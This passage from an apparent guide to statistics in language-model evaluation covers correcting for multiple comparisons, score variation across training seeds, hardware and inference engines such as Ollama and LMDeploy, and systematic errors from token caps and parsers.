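Althoubi corrected for multiple comparisons across 280 tests of whether weighting answers by confidence beats a plain majority vote. Five tests looked significant before the correction, fewer than the 14 expected by chance, and none did after it. Reporting only those five would have suggested an improvement that the full set doesn't support.

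In the paired example, the p-value of 2.3% is good evidence if A against B was the only planned comparison. If it was the best of three comparisons, the p-value would have to be below 1.7%. Evaluators can limit this problem by choosing one main comparison before they see the results.

### What the interval leaves out

An interval calculated from one model's answers doesn't reflect how much the results would vary if the model were trained again. Twist and colleagues compared two training seeds across 24 combinations of model, training method and test, and found that the final VR differed between seeds by up to 6.6 points. That is much smaller than Qwen3-8B's 38-point fall on GSM8K, but about four times the 1.6-point gap between its two masking methods on chemistry.

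*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and tested the resulting models with no randomness in their answers. On a test of 1,000 items, the sampling margin was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Showing that one training method is better than another therefore requires several training runs per method, though comparing two finished models does not.

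Hardware can also shift a score. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points. Some of that difference is probably chance, because ten-run averages from five identical clusters would still span about four points given the usual variation between seeds in their study.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports a larger effect from the inference engine, the software that runs the model. A 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation scored 78.5% on GSM8K with a reference program and 61.9% with the engine Ollama, which is the 16.6-point spread mentioned earlier. Three of the other engines were within 0.3 points of the reference, and LMDeploy scored 73.5%.

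The gap appears only when the engine changes. More runs on the same engine wouldn't have revealed it, because this model's GSM8K score was identical across the 12 seeds Pape and colleagues used on each engine. More questions wouldn't have helped either, since the full test already has a sampling margin of only about two points.

The size of the effect depends on the model. For Qwen3 Thinking 30B, the GSM8K scores differed by less than 0.4 points between engines. Verma found that even within one engine, changing only the component that computes attention altered the text of 39% to 55% of responses. Many of these changes leave the answer the same, but an evaluator can't assume that all of them do. Two models in a comparison should run on the same engine, version and hardware, and the report should name all three.

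Intervals also leave out errors that affect every run in the same direction, such as those caused by a low token cap or a parser that doesn't recognize a tag convention. Worst-case bounds can allow for missing answers, but the sampling margin has to be added to them.

With a cap of eight tokens, the Wilson interval for Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score runs from 0.01% to 0.43%. This estimates accuracy under that cap very precisely, but the interval is more than 90 points below the model's score when it has enough tokens to finish.
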